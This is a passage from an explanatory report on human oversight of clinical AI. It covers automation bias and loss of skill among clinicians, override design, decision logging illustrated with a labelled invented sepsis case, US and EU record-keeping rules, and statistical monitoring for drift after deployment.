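CORA's citations were meant to help doctors judge its answers. Chanda and colleagues looked at 48 cases in which a doctor started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

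Those numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random. Doctors who were already unsure may have been more likely to find a citation convincing, or the questions with convincing citations may have been harder. Still, the result gives hospitals good reason to test whether an assistant's sources actually support its advice, because clinicians may scrutinise advice less when its sources appear to support it.

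#### Explanations and biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants would catch more errors if the software explained its advice. Participants judged why patients in written cases could not breathe properly, and a model estimated the chances of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease.

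The researchers deliberately biased some of the models. For example, one rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw a heatmap, a coloured image showing which parts of the chest X-ray influenced the model. Without any advice, participants were right 73.0% of the time.

| | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
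| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from biased models by about 2 points, but this could be due to chance, because the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 points worse to 7 points better. Even with a 7-point benefit, clinicians would still have done about 4 points worse than with no advice.

Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that some heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. A heatmap shows which features the model used but not why they should matter, so to find the error a doctor would have had to realise that the model was using the bones to estimate the patient's age.

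Heatmaps also added little to a model's prediction in another study. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The increase from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

Explanations in words may work better if clinicians can check each step. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested several explanation formats on 101 radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. But fluent reasoning can persuade people of a wrong answer. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which explanations containing errors still made doctors more likely to agree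 with a diagnosis.

#### Studies that found little automation bias

In a randomised trial of software for reading lung tissue samples, pathologists rarely made errors by following it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and that only 12 readings met the researchers' definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. This low rate of harm depends heavily on the software being right about 98% of the time, and the same pathologists might do much worse with less accurate software.

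*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients. The researchers could not reliably tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received the chatbot's help, which suggests that the doctors were not copying its assessments. However, the trial did not test how doctors would respond to advice known to be wrong.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians may also become worse at working without the software. The best-known evidence comes from a study of colonoscopies at four centres in Poland (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Doctors there had begun using software during some examinations to mark possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without the software before and after it was introduced.

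Before they started using the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The researchers suggest that doctors who had become used to the software paid less attention without it.

The study was not a randomised test of whether software erodes skill, so something else may have contributed to the drop in detection. The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled in the later period, and busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly. The patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Even with the software, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a lower rate than they had earlier without it. The loss of skill may have been too severe for the software to offset, but it is more plausible that workload or differences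 between patients explain part of the drop.

The comparison also covered only a few months. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for a year, then test all of them without it on similar patients. If it confirmed a loss of skill, hospitals could expect the clinicians meant to catch the software's errors to become less able to do so over time.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

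#### Stating uncertainty

The most direct test of a remedy for automation bias is a trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint. It gave 72 doctors six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors added deliberately. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, yellow or green light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (range 1.4 to 13.9).

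The rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families, not ChatGPT's own confidence, so the doctors were in effect getting a second opinion. This should work well for errors that researchers insert into one model's answer, because the other models are unlikely to share them. It may work less well for real errors that models have learned from similar data. If the models shared an error, the doctors would see a green light beside wrong advice and might trust it more.

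A model's uncertainty can also be used to select which cases a doctor should judge. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* examined this with chest X-rays analysed for signs of a severe lung injury. Doctors were more accurate on the X-rays where the model's uncertainty was high, and the model was often more accurate where doctors were unsure. Having the model read first and passing uncertain cases to doctors gave better results than either alone. But no doctor would then check the model's high-confidence errors, and the chatbots in the psychiatric triage study had high confidence in their answers for every emergency they under-triaged.

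#### Recording the clinician's judgement first

A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the software's has to notice any disagreement. The 2026 trial cited in *AI Consilium* found that AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it was used as a first or a second opinion. This result supports using AI in either order more than it supports making the doctor go first.

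The doctors who used CORA also recorded their own answers first, but in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong, they abandoned their answer. Recording an answer may also make doctors reluctant to change it when they should. Chanda and colleagues had no comparison group that saw CORA's answer immediately, so their study cannot show whether recording an answer first does more good than harm.

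#### Training, reasons and fewer interruptions

Training is not enough by itself, since all the doctors in the ChatGPT trials had received some and errors still misled them. But it may help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they have had training in AI, and Blomberg and colleagues thought in hindsight that they should have trained the dispatchers more.

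Some systems require clinicians to give a reason before overriding an alert. Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025), in *SimClinician*, cite a system in which this requirement reduced inappropriate prescribing. In their own study, which used simulated clinicians, a confirmation step increased acceptance of the software's assessments by 23%. Higher acceptance does not necessarily mean better decisions, because clinicians may accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice when overriding takes more clicks than accepting. Requiring a reason therefore makes most sense for warnings that are nearly always correct.

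Reducing the number of alerts should ease fatigue, but it does not necessarily help more patients. Raising the sepsis alert threshold at Mass General Brigham, for example, would lower sensitivity from 82% to 60%. If nurses had been responding to 60% of correct alerts, they would need to respond to at least 82% at the higher threshold to reach as many septic patients. A hospital can avoid this trade-off by removing alerts that are almost never useful, or by listing minor ones instead of interrupting the clinician.

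### What a real power to override requires

Requiring clinicians to make the final decision has little effect if they cannot realistically reject the system's advice. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people overseeing software need enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. Making them responsible without giving them that control creates only the appearance of oversight.

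Checking advice takes time, and emergency nurses in China have three to five minutes to assess a patient, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). One of the 18 Shanghai nurses interviewed for the study described windows popping up one after another while five or six patients queued behind the one she was registering. If a hospital buys software to speed up triage, nurses may have no time to disagree with its advice.

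Clinicians also need information that lets them find the error. A doctor who sees only that the man with pneumonia scored 50 cannot tell that someone typed his breathing rate as 18 instead of 28, but she could check the rate against his actual breathing if the software showed it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more when its advice is harder to check, so making checks quick could reduce automation bias.

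Clinicians also need the competence to choose something better than the advice. The same review reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, although decision support is often meant to help them. A hospital could let them override advice on their own when the safer choice is obvious, such as giving a patient a higher priority, and make a senior colleague easy to reach when it is not.

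Finally, clinicians need protection from unfair blame. Nurses using triage software in Shanghai could change its result, but they had no clear rules about when to do so or who would then be responsible. Mao and colleagues think that junior nurses may therefore follow the software and that senior nurses may hesitate to correct it for fear of disputes. They inferred this from interviews and did not measure it, but the incentive is plausible. If a patient dies after a nurse overrides the software, her decision stands out, whereas a nurse who followed wrong advice can point to the software, although a court may not accept this as an excuse.

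A hospital can check whether staff can override the system in practice by reviewing a sample of wrong recommendations and counting how many of them staff corrected. The proportion corrected gives an estimate of *b*, which cannot be estimated from an override rate.

### Training software on overrides

When a doctor rejects a recommendation and chooses something else, the record shows which of two treatments the doctor preferred. Singh and colleagues at the company Altitude propose using these preferences to improve the software. Developers already train language models in a similar way, by asking people which of two answers they prefer.

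An override is not always evidence that the advice was wrong. Singh and colleagues distinguish five reasons for one:

- **Context:** the doctor knows something that is not in the record, for example that the patient has stopped taking a drug.
- **Judgement:** the doctor has the same information but disagrees.
- **Workflow:** the doctor agrees but has no time to act during this visit.
- **Protocol:** a hospital rule requires something else.
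- **Capability:** the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice.

Suppose the software correctly recommends a heart failure drug, but 35 of 50 clinicians have never started a patient on it and refer the patient to a cardiologist instead. Software that learned from the majority would stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. They would give more weight to clinicians with greater capability, using this formula:

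probability of preferring the alternative = σ(β × (value of alternative − value of recommendation))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The weight β equals β₀ + β₁ × capability, where capability ranges from 0 to 1. If β₀ is 0.1 and β₁ is 1, a clinician with a capability of 0.2 has a weight of 0.3 and one with a capability of 0.9 has a weight of 1. In a simplified vote, the 35 inexperienced clinicians would count for 10.5 and the 15 experienced ones for 15, so the software would keep recommending the drug.

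It is hard to tell which clinicians are capable. The proposed method estimates this partly from how well the software's current values predict each clinician's choices. A doctor who keeps correcting a real error in the software could therefore look incompetent, and her overrides would count for less. If the 15 experienced clinicians share a bad habit, the weighting will also let them outvote 35 colleagues who are right.

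Some errors could also go unnoticed. If the software learns not to recommend cardiology referrals, clinicians can no longer accept or override that recommendation, so no new data will correct the error. The override rate may even fall while patients who need a cardiologist go without one. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally showing recommendations that the software has learned not to make and comparing its advice with clinical guidelines.

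They would also check the trained software against patients' outcomes and reject it if the actions it recommends lead to worse results. This check is essential, but it is subject to the same confounding as other treatment recommendations learned from records, because doctors may override advice mostly for their sickest patients. They acknowledge this problem and have not yet published results showing that their method works. Until someone shows that it works, it is safer to use overrides to choose cases for expert review than to retrain the software on them automatically.

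## What must be recorded to trace a decision

Experts reviewing an override or a late treatment need to know what the software displayed at the time, and the patient's chart may not show this. A chart records the patient's blood pressure at 2 a.m., but not necessarily the score the software calculated from it, the threshold in use that night, or who received the alert.

### An invented incident

A 66-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. A sepsis model scores her every 15 minutes and sends an alert if her score reaches 60, after which the software silences further alerts for eight hours. She develops sepsis at about 2 a.m. but gets no antibiotics until 9 a.m., and a week later investigators ask why.

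Her chart shows a breathing rate of 28 and low blood pressure at 2 a.m. When the investigators enter those readings into the model, it gives a score of 71. The software apparently should have sent an alert at 2:15, so they suspect a technical fault. A complete log leads to a different conclusion:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:30 | The score reaches 61. The night doctor gets an alert, examines the woman and dismisses it, giving "pain after surgery" as the reason. |
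| 2:15 | The model calculates a score of 52 from readings taken at 22:00. |
| 3:40 | A nurse types in the readings she took at 2:00 but enters the breathing rate as 18 instead of 28. |
| 3:45 | The score is 57. |
| 4:50 | The nurse corrects the breathing rate. |
| 5:00 | The score is 71, but the software is still silencing alerts. |
| 6:30 | The silence ends and the software sends an alert to the night doctor, whose shift ended at 6:00. |
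| 8:40 | The day doctor reaches the woman on her round and suspects sepsis. |

The investigators can also use this log to work out what would have helped. Typing the readings promptly and correctly would not have produced an earlier alert, because the software was silencing alerts until 6:30. Without the silencing, the night doctor would have received an alert at 5:00, or at 2:15 if the readings had also been typed promptly and correctly. If the hospital only retrained the nurse, the next patient would therefore face the same risk.

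Each record in the log helps to identify a different cause:

| Record | Cause it can reveal | If the record is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | An update changed the scores | Investigators may test a different model from the one that scored her |
| Inputs as the model received them | Readings arrived late or wrong | The model seems to have ignored a breathing rate of 28 |
| Score and time of calculation | The model underrated her risk or did not run | A low score looks the same as no score |
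| Threshold | The hospital had set it too high | Nobody can tell whether 57 should have triggered an alert |
| Silencing | An earlier alert blocked a later one | The missing alert at 5:00 looks like a software fault |
| What the software displayed, and to whom | The alert went to the wrong person | The doctor on duty seems to have ignored the 6:30 alert |
| Response and reason | Someone dismissed a correct alert, or had no time to act | The 22:30 alert may look as if nobody examined her |
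| Later corrections to the chart | Someone changed a reading afterwards | Nobody can tell whether the nurse corrected it that night or after the investigation began |

The log needs to record both when the nurse took each reading and when it reached the model. Most of the confusion in this case comes from a chart that shows only the 2:00 measurement.

The hospital also has to log every score, including those that trigger no alert. If it logs only the alerts, it will have detailed records of false alarms but almost no record of the cases the system missed.

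### What to record for a language model

When a doctor consults a language model, the log has to include the full answer the doctor saw, because investigators often cannot reproduce it later. They can recalculate a risk score if they have the original model, settings and inputs, but a language model's output is usually partly random. Suppose an assistant recommends a harmful drug in 20% of runs. If investigators ask the doctor's question five more times, there is about a 33% chance that none of the answers will recommend the drug, and they may wrongly conclude that the doctor misremembered.

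It also has to include everything that went into the answer: the model version, the instructions from the developer and the hospital, the doctor's question, the patient data that the software added and the passages it retrieved. Suppose an assistant recommends the usual dose of an antibiotic for a man whose kidneys are failing. There are several possible causes:

- If his kidney results were not among the patient data, the connection to the health record failed.
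- If the results were there but no retrieved passage covered lower doses, the search failed.
- If the assistant had both the results and the right passage, the model failed to use them.
- If the hospital's instructions limited answers to two sentences, they may have caused the assistant to leave out the warning.

The hospital should save the text of the guideline passages as well as links to them, because the publisher may revise the guideline before anyone investigates.

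Agents need a longer log because they take several steps and may retain information between visits. The log should list each search or action, who approved it, and what the agent retrieved from memory. If an agent withholds a drug on Wednesday because of a correction a doctor made on Monday, investigators will not find the reason in Wednesday's data. Dinc and Ardic argue that the results of an agent's checks on its own work should also go into an auditable log, and that any changes should follow rules set in advance. If an agent keeps adapting without supervision, its decisions are harder to reproduce and responsibility is harder to assign.

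### Documentation, explanations and logs

People use "transparency" to mean documentation of a model, an explanation of one output or a log of events, but these help answer different questions.

Documentation describes the model's purpose and how the developer built and tested it. In the woman's case, it might show that the developer had tested the model mostly on emergency patients, which would have been a reason for the hospital to test it on surgical wards first. Documentation cannot show what happened on the night she became ill.

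An explanation lists what raised or lowered a particular score. At 3:45, it might have drawn the nurse's attention to the mistyped breathing rate. But it cannot prove that the reading was correct or that anyone saw the score. It also does not necessarily improve decisions, as the trials of heatmaps found. A language model's explanation is even weaker evidence, because it is also generated text and may not match how the model arrived at its answer.

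Investigators can use a log to establish the order of events, provided that nobody can alter it unnoticed. They need other evidence to show that the model was suitable for surgical patients, or that a doctor who closed an alert had read it. If the entries show no other fault and the model gave the woman a score of 40, investigators can tell from the log that the model underrated her risk, but not why.

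Results from WISeR, a US government pilot programme, show why it is useful to record both the software's output and the final decision. Companies in the pilot use AI to help decide whether Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, will approve certain treatments in advance. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the software approved 62% of requests in Texas, and clinicians' review raised the total to 84%. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the software had not approved. The software may pass all doubtful requests to a clinician, so the 58% is not necessarily an error rate. But nobody could tell from the final figure of 84% alone how much the clinicians' review had changed.

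### The US rule on documentation

US regulators have tried to make developers document predictive tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for health-record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In January 2024, ONC published a rule, HTI-1, that set requirements for predictive tools supplied by developers of certified software. Arnold & Porter's *ONC Final Rule Focuses on AI and Algorithm Transparency* (2024) explains that such tools include any software that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction or recommendation, so language models would probably count.

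From January 2025, certified software had to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool. These covered who had built and paid for it, its intended use, its training data, its known risks, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. The descriptions had to be in plain language and available on the screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Developers also had to manage the tools' risks. Ropes & Gray's *HHS ONC Finalizes Rule with New Requirements for Use of AI* (2023) notes that they had to review the information and update it when necessary.

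The 31 attributes would have been of limited use to the investigators in the woman's case because they describe the model, not the scores it gave her. They could also be incomplete. Hospitals and other companies could fill in the attributes for their own tools, but ONC decided not to require software to indicate when another party's attributes were unavailable, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. Most hospitals with predictive AI use some models from companies other than their record supplier, so this gap could affect many tools.

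#### Did anyone read it?

ONC changed its position on the value of this information within about a year. It had once estimated that better sepsis models chosen with the help of this information could save up to $3 billion over ten years, and its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their hospital's leaders and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" In December 2025, the office, by then called ASTP/ONC, proposed to abolish the attributes. ASTP/ONC (2025) wrote that it had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at, recorded or changed an attribute, or that the rule had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local patients.

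Developers had told ONC that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes. They also complained that the rule burdened makers of certified software but left out many other technology companies that sell similar tools. That objection is fair, but extending the rule to those companies would resolve it just as well as abolishing the rule would. ONC said it lacked the legal authority to treat all such products alike.

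The lack of public evidence is a weaker argument. The requirement had been in force for less than a year, and a hospital has little reason to announce that a committee read a description before buying a model. Nonalgorithmic argues that the information was mainly for the people who buy and oversee the software, not clinicians. ONC's statement covered administrators too, but it counted only public evidence. Record software could have logged how often anyone opened the descriptions, which would have been much better evidence for either side.

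#### What the final rule kept

The proposal drew more than 6,400 comments. According to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026), the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged. But ONC removed the source attributes and the duty to manage risks in its final rule, HTI-5, published on October 28, 2026. The change takes effect on December 28.

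ONC had also proposed removing all its privacy and security criteria, including those for audit reports and tamper-resistant records, but National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that ONC kept them. These criteria mainly concern who viewed or changed a patient's information. They should help show when the nurse corrected the breathing rate, but they do not require a record of the model's score or of a silenced alert.

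HTI-5 also keeps a requirement that users be able to record feedback on rule-based advice, which the regulation calls "evidence-based". The exported data must include the advice, the action taken, the user, the date and the location. This requirement comes close to an override log, but it does not cover predictive models such as the one that produced the woman's sepsis score.

Hospitals can still require the attributes in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic recommends doing so for the original purchase and every update. They should also ask for the logs. A large health system may have enough bargaining power to get both, but a small independent hospital may not. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians objected to the change because it shifts the work of vetting AI to them. It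 adds that ONC may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

### The EU's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include software for triaging emergency patients, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the systems, and monitor how they work in use.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. A developer of medical software might therefore argue that a log of scores and alerts is enough, even without the inputs. In the woman's case, such a log would show a score of 57 at 3:45 but not the mistyped breathing rate that produced it.

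Once these duties apply, developers and the organisations that use the systems must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Developers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. If the woman's family complained after eight months, the hospital might still have her chart and the developer's description of the model but no record of her scores. A hospital would do better to keep a patient's log entries for as long as it keeps their chart.

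### The costs of keeping records

Most risk scores take up so little storage that space is a weak reason not to log them. A 500-bed hospital that scores every patient every 15 minutes produces 48,000 scores a day, or about 17.5 million a year. At two kilobytes each, a year's entries take up about 35 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Language models need more space because each question may come with a large part of the patient's record, but 5,000 questions a day at 200 kilobytes each would add only one gigabyte a day.

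Privacy is a more serious concern, because a log that copies each patient's data creates another place from which the data can leak. A doctor's questions to an assistant may also contain suspicions that were never entered in the chart. Hospitals can reduce the risk by giving people access only to the parts of the log they need. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between staff who check individual outputs, developers who look for patterns over many cases, and compliance officers who enforce rules and contracts. A developer looking for a fall in accuracy rarely needs patients' names, but someone investigating the woman's treatment must be able to identify her.

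Trade secrets need not prevent an investigation, because the version number, inputs, score and threshold do not reveal the model's formula. But to test whether the model would have given a different score, investigators need a working copy of the version the hospital was using, which the developer may have replaced. The developer could keep old versions and run the test itself, but it would be checking its own product. An independent expert bound by a confidentiality agreement would be more credible.

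Hospitals can also use the logs to monitor staff. Nonalgorithmic advises them to record overridden alerts, reversed outputs and how long each review took. If doctors close most alerts within two seconds, they are probably not reading them, so the hospital has reason to improve the alerts. But if managers use these times to discipline individuals, doctors may leave alerts open longer without reading them, or give whichever reason for an override is least likely to cause trouble, which would make the log less useful for safety as well. Hospitals would reduce this problem by reporting response times only by ward and looking at individuals only after a specific incident, though this could also hide a single doctor who dismisses every alert unread.

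## Watching a system after it is in use

The log that showed why the 66-year-old woman got her antibiotics late can also show problems before they harm anyone, if someone checks it regularly. A system that passed every test before launch may become less accurate afterwards, and a doctor who treats one patient at a time is unlikely to notice.

### What changes after launch

Drift is a change over time in patients, data or practice that alters a system's performance. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), a consultation by the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the US, lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and healthcare infrastructure among the causes. A sepsis model could go wrong in several ways:

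- **Patients:** The hospital opens a cancer centre. Chemotherapy lowers the white blood cell count, so a model that expects a high count during an infection misses more cases.
- **Coding:** The laboratory renames its lactate test. The model no longer finds the results and scores these patients as if their lactate were normal.
- **Equipment:** A new analyser reports lactate in different units, so a normal result of 1 arrives as 9. The model treats healthy patients as if they were close to death.
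- **Treatment practice:** Doctors start treating infections earlier, and the share of patients who develop sepsis falls from 3.3% to 2%. With the sensitivity and specificity measured at Tufts, PPV drops from about 15% to 9%, although the model ranks patients as well as before.
- **Software:** The developer releases a new version that gives the same patients different scores, as in the Norwegian mammogram data.

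The new lactate units would cause a flood of alerts within hours, while the cancer centre would reduce the system's sensitivity over months. A hospital needs different measures to catch each problem.

### A monitoring programme

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients a week, of whom 33 develop sepsis, and its sepsis model performs as the Epic model did at Tufts. The model would flag about 140 patients a week, 20 of them correctly.

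The hospital first runs the model in silent mode. The scores cannot yet affect treatment, so the results provide a baseline. Three weeks of data would give an estimate of sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points, and about 11 weeks would narrow that to 5 points. Silent mode cannot measure how staff respond to alerts, so the baseline for those responses has to come from the first weeks of live use.

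After launch, the hospital tracks four kinds of measure:

| Measure | Example | When the hospital knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of patients with no lactate result | The same day |
| Alert volume | Number of alerts | The same day |
| Response | Share of alerts after which someone examines the patient within 30 minutes | Within days |
| Accuracy | Sensitivity, PPV and calibration, overall and by group | After weeks or months |

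Checks on inputs and alert volume can catch errors in lactate data before anyone knows which patients had sepsis. But they can't replace checks on accuracy, because a change in treatment can make a model's predictions wrong while its inputs look the same.

Every measure also varies by chance. Control limits mark the range that chance could reasonably explain, and hospitals often set them three standard deviations above and below the baseline. For a baseline of 140 alerts a week among 1,000 patients, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.14 × 0.86), or about 11, so the limits are 107 and 173 alerts a week. Real counts vary more than this formula assumes, for example during a flu outbreak, so the hospital should widen the limits if the silent period shows this extra variation.

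Monitoring limits are useful only if someone investigates when they are crossed. Gaube and colleagues argue that hospitals must explicitly assign people to oversight and train them for it. In their example of a tool that reads head scans, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses and clinical safety officers watch for drift. The US health department's technology office (ASTP, 2025) reports that three-quarters of hospitals said several entities were accountable for evaluating their predictive AI. Sharing the work makes sense because a technician can spot a broken laboratory connection and a doctor can judge whether an alert was reasonable, but one named person should be responsible for making sure the work is done.

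#### When to switch a system off

ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, told a conference in November 2026 that health systems should decide who has authority over a tool before they introduce it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) adds that someone needs to be responsible for overriding the tool at once, suspending it across a unit and deciding when it is safe to restart. A doctor on a night shift may be the first to notice a fault, but she can stop the software on every ward only if the hospital has given her that power or there is someone with that power she can call during the night.

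A rule for switching off a system should compare the faulty system with having no system. If the new lactate units raise alerts to 600 a week, nurses cannot answer them all, and the hospital loses little by turning the alerts off until it fixes the units. If sensitivity falls from 62% to 50%, the model still flags 16 or 17 of the 33 sepsis cases each week. Turning it off could leave some of those patients untreated for longer, so the hospital would probably do better to lower the threshold while it looks for the cause. For software that recommends drug doses, one confirmed dangerous recommendation may be enough reason to switch it off.

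The hospital needs to have a substitute for the software ready, such as a simple score that nurses calculate by hand. Staff who have relied on the software for two years may need to practise using the substitute.

### How long it takes to notice a fall in sensitivity

The number of sepsis cases needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from 62% to 50% is:

n = [1.645 × √(0.62 × 0.38) + 0.84 × √(0.50 × 0.50)]² / (0.62 − 0.50)² ≈ 103

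The value 1.645 limits the chance of a false signal to 5% when nothing has changed. It comes from a one-sided test, because the hospital is looking only for a fall. The value 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. The hospital would expect the model to flag about 64 of 103 cases and would investigate if it flagged 55 or fewer.

At 33 cases a week, the hospital takes about three weeks to collect 103. For a group with a tenth as many cases, such as patients who speak little English, it takes 31 weeks. Either way, the fall causes about 12 extra missed cases before the hospital has enough data, but in the smaller group they are spread over those 31 weeks.

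Checking only the overall figure would make a fall in the smaller group much harder to detect. If sensitivity fell to 50% in that group alone, overall sensitivity would fall only from 62% to 60.8%, and detecting that change would take about 10,000 cases, or six years. A larger fall, to 40%, takes only about 30 cases to detect. Collecting those cases takes one week for the whole hospital and nine weeks for the smaller group.

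A hospital that repeated the test every three weeks would have about a 58% chance of at least one false signal a year, even if the model never changed. Limits of three standard deviations cause far fewer false signals but are slow to detect a real drop in sensitivity. A weekly chart would signal only if the model flagged 12 or fewer of the 33 cases. With a true sensitivity of 50%, this happens in only 8% of weeks, so the hospital would wait 12 weeks on average for a signal.

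A cumulative sum chart is faster because it adds up small shortfalls. Each week, the hospital calculates:

new total = old total + 18.5 − number of cases flagged

If the result is below zero, it resets to zero. The 18.5 is halfway between the 20.5 flagged cases expected at 62% sensitivity and the 16.5 expected at 50%. Suppose the hospital investigates when the total exceeds 8:

| Week | Cases flagged out of 33 | Running total |
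|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 15 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 17 | 9.5 |

The total passes its limit in week 5, though no single week comes close to the weekly chart's limit of 12. On average, the chart of the total would detect the fall in about five weeks and give a false signal roughly once every five or six years.

No chart can make up for having very few cases. A small hospital with two sepsis cases a week would need a year to collect 103. It could pool its results with similar hospitals that use the same version of the software, but pooling might hide a fault that affects only one of them, such as a broken laboratory connection.

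### When successful treatment looks like failure

These calculations assume that the hospital can count missed cases and correct alerts accurately. Once alerts are live, successful treatment can distort both. Suppose 100 patients are heading for deterioration, the model flags 62 of them, and treatment prevents half of the flagged patients from deteriorating:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
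| Heading for deterioration | 62 | 38 | 100 |
| Treatment prevents it | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Deteriorate | 31 | 38 | 69 |

The records contain 69 deteriorations, of which the model flagged 31, so its sensitivity appears to be 45%. The 31 patients whose deterioration the alerts helped prevent count as false alarms. If the model flagged 425 patients in all, its PPV would appear to be 7% instead of 15%. A hospital that compared these figures with its silent-mode baseline would conclude that the model had failed in its first weeks of use.

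If *s* is the true sensitivity and *e* is the share of flagged cases that treatment prevents, then:

apparent sensitivity = *s*(1 − *e*) / (1 − *se*)

The error can also hide a problem. If nurses tire of false alarms and stop responding, *e* falls to zero. Apparent sensitivity then rises from 45% to 62%, so the model seems to improve even though 31 more patients deteriorate. The hospital would notice only if it also tracked responses and the total number of deteriorations. This is the reverse of the self-fulfilling cancer predictions, where withholding treatment made a harmful model look accurate.

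The problem mainly affects systems that predict something treatment can prevent. A hospital can measure the accuracy of an image-flagging tool much more directly, because a radiologist can see a bleed on a head scan whether or not the software flagged it.

#### Possible remedies

Clinicians could review a sample of flagged patients who did not deteriorate and judge whether treatment had prevented it. But they would often be guessing, since a patient who recovered after antibiotics may have had a mild infection or none. The hospital could instead count every flagged patient who received urgent treatment as a correct alert, but then a false alarm that led to needless antibiotics would also count as correct.

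A hospital can measure a system's sensitivity more accurately by silencing all alerts for a randomly chosen share of patients, say 10%, because treatment prompted by the alerts then cannot distort the result. It can also compare these patients with the rest to find out whether the alerts help.

On the same invented figures, randomly withholding alerts would allow about one preventable deterioration a week. With 33 cases a week, the group without alerts would have 3.3, so collecting 103 would take 31 weeks. The model would have flagged 64 of those patients, and alerts would have prevented deterioration in 32 of the 64. An undetected fall in sensitivity to 50% would add about two preventable deteriorations a week. Even if random withholding detected drift immediately and nothing else detected it, the model would have to be drifting about half the time for withholding to prevent more deteriorations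 than it allowed.

It is therefore hard to justify permanently withholding alerts that are known to work this well. Withholding is easier to justify when the benefit is uncertain, and the trials that Yin and colleagues combined did not establish that alerts reduce deaths. Patients without alerts are then not clearly worse off, and the hospital would learn whether the system is worth keeping. The hospital should get approval from an ethics committee, set an end date, and tell clinicians that it is withholding some alerts so that they don't take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

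A hospital could reduce the risk by withholding alerts only for patients whose scores are just above the threshold, but it would then learn less about the sickest patients.

### How many hospitals check their models

In a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, about 65% used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota. Of those, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Healthcare Dive reports that these evaluations used the health system's own data. Hospitals were more likely to evaluate their models if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or had developed their own models.

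The 2024 figures look better. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 82% evaluated accuracy, 74% evaluated bias and 79% evaluated or monitored their tools after launch, according to Healthcare Dive's report on ASTP's survey brief. Some of the rise may be real, but the 2024 figures may also include checks that did not use local data.

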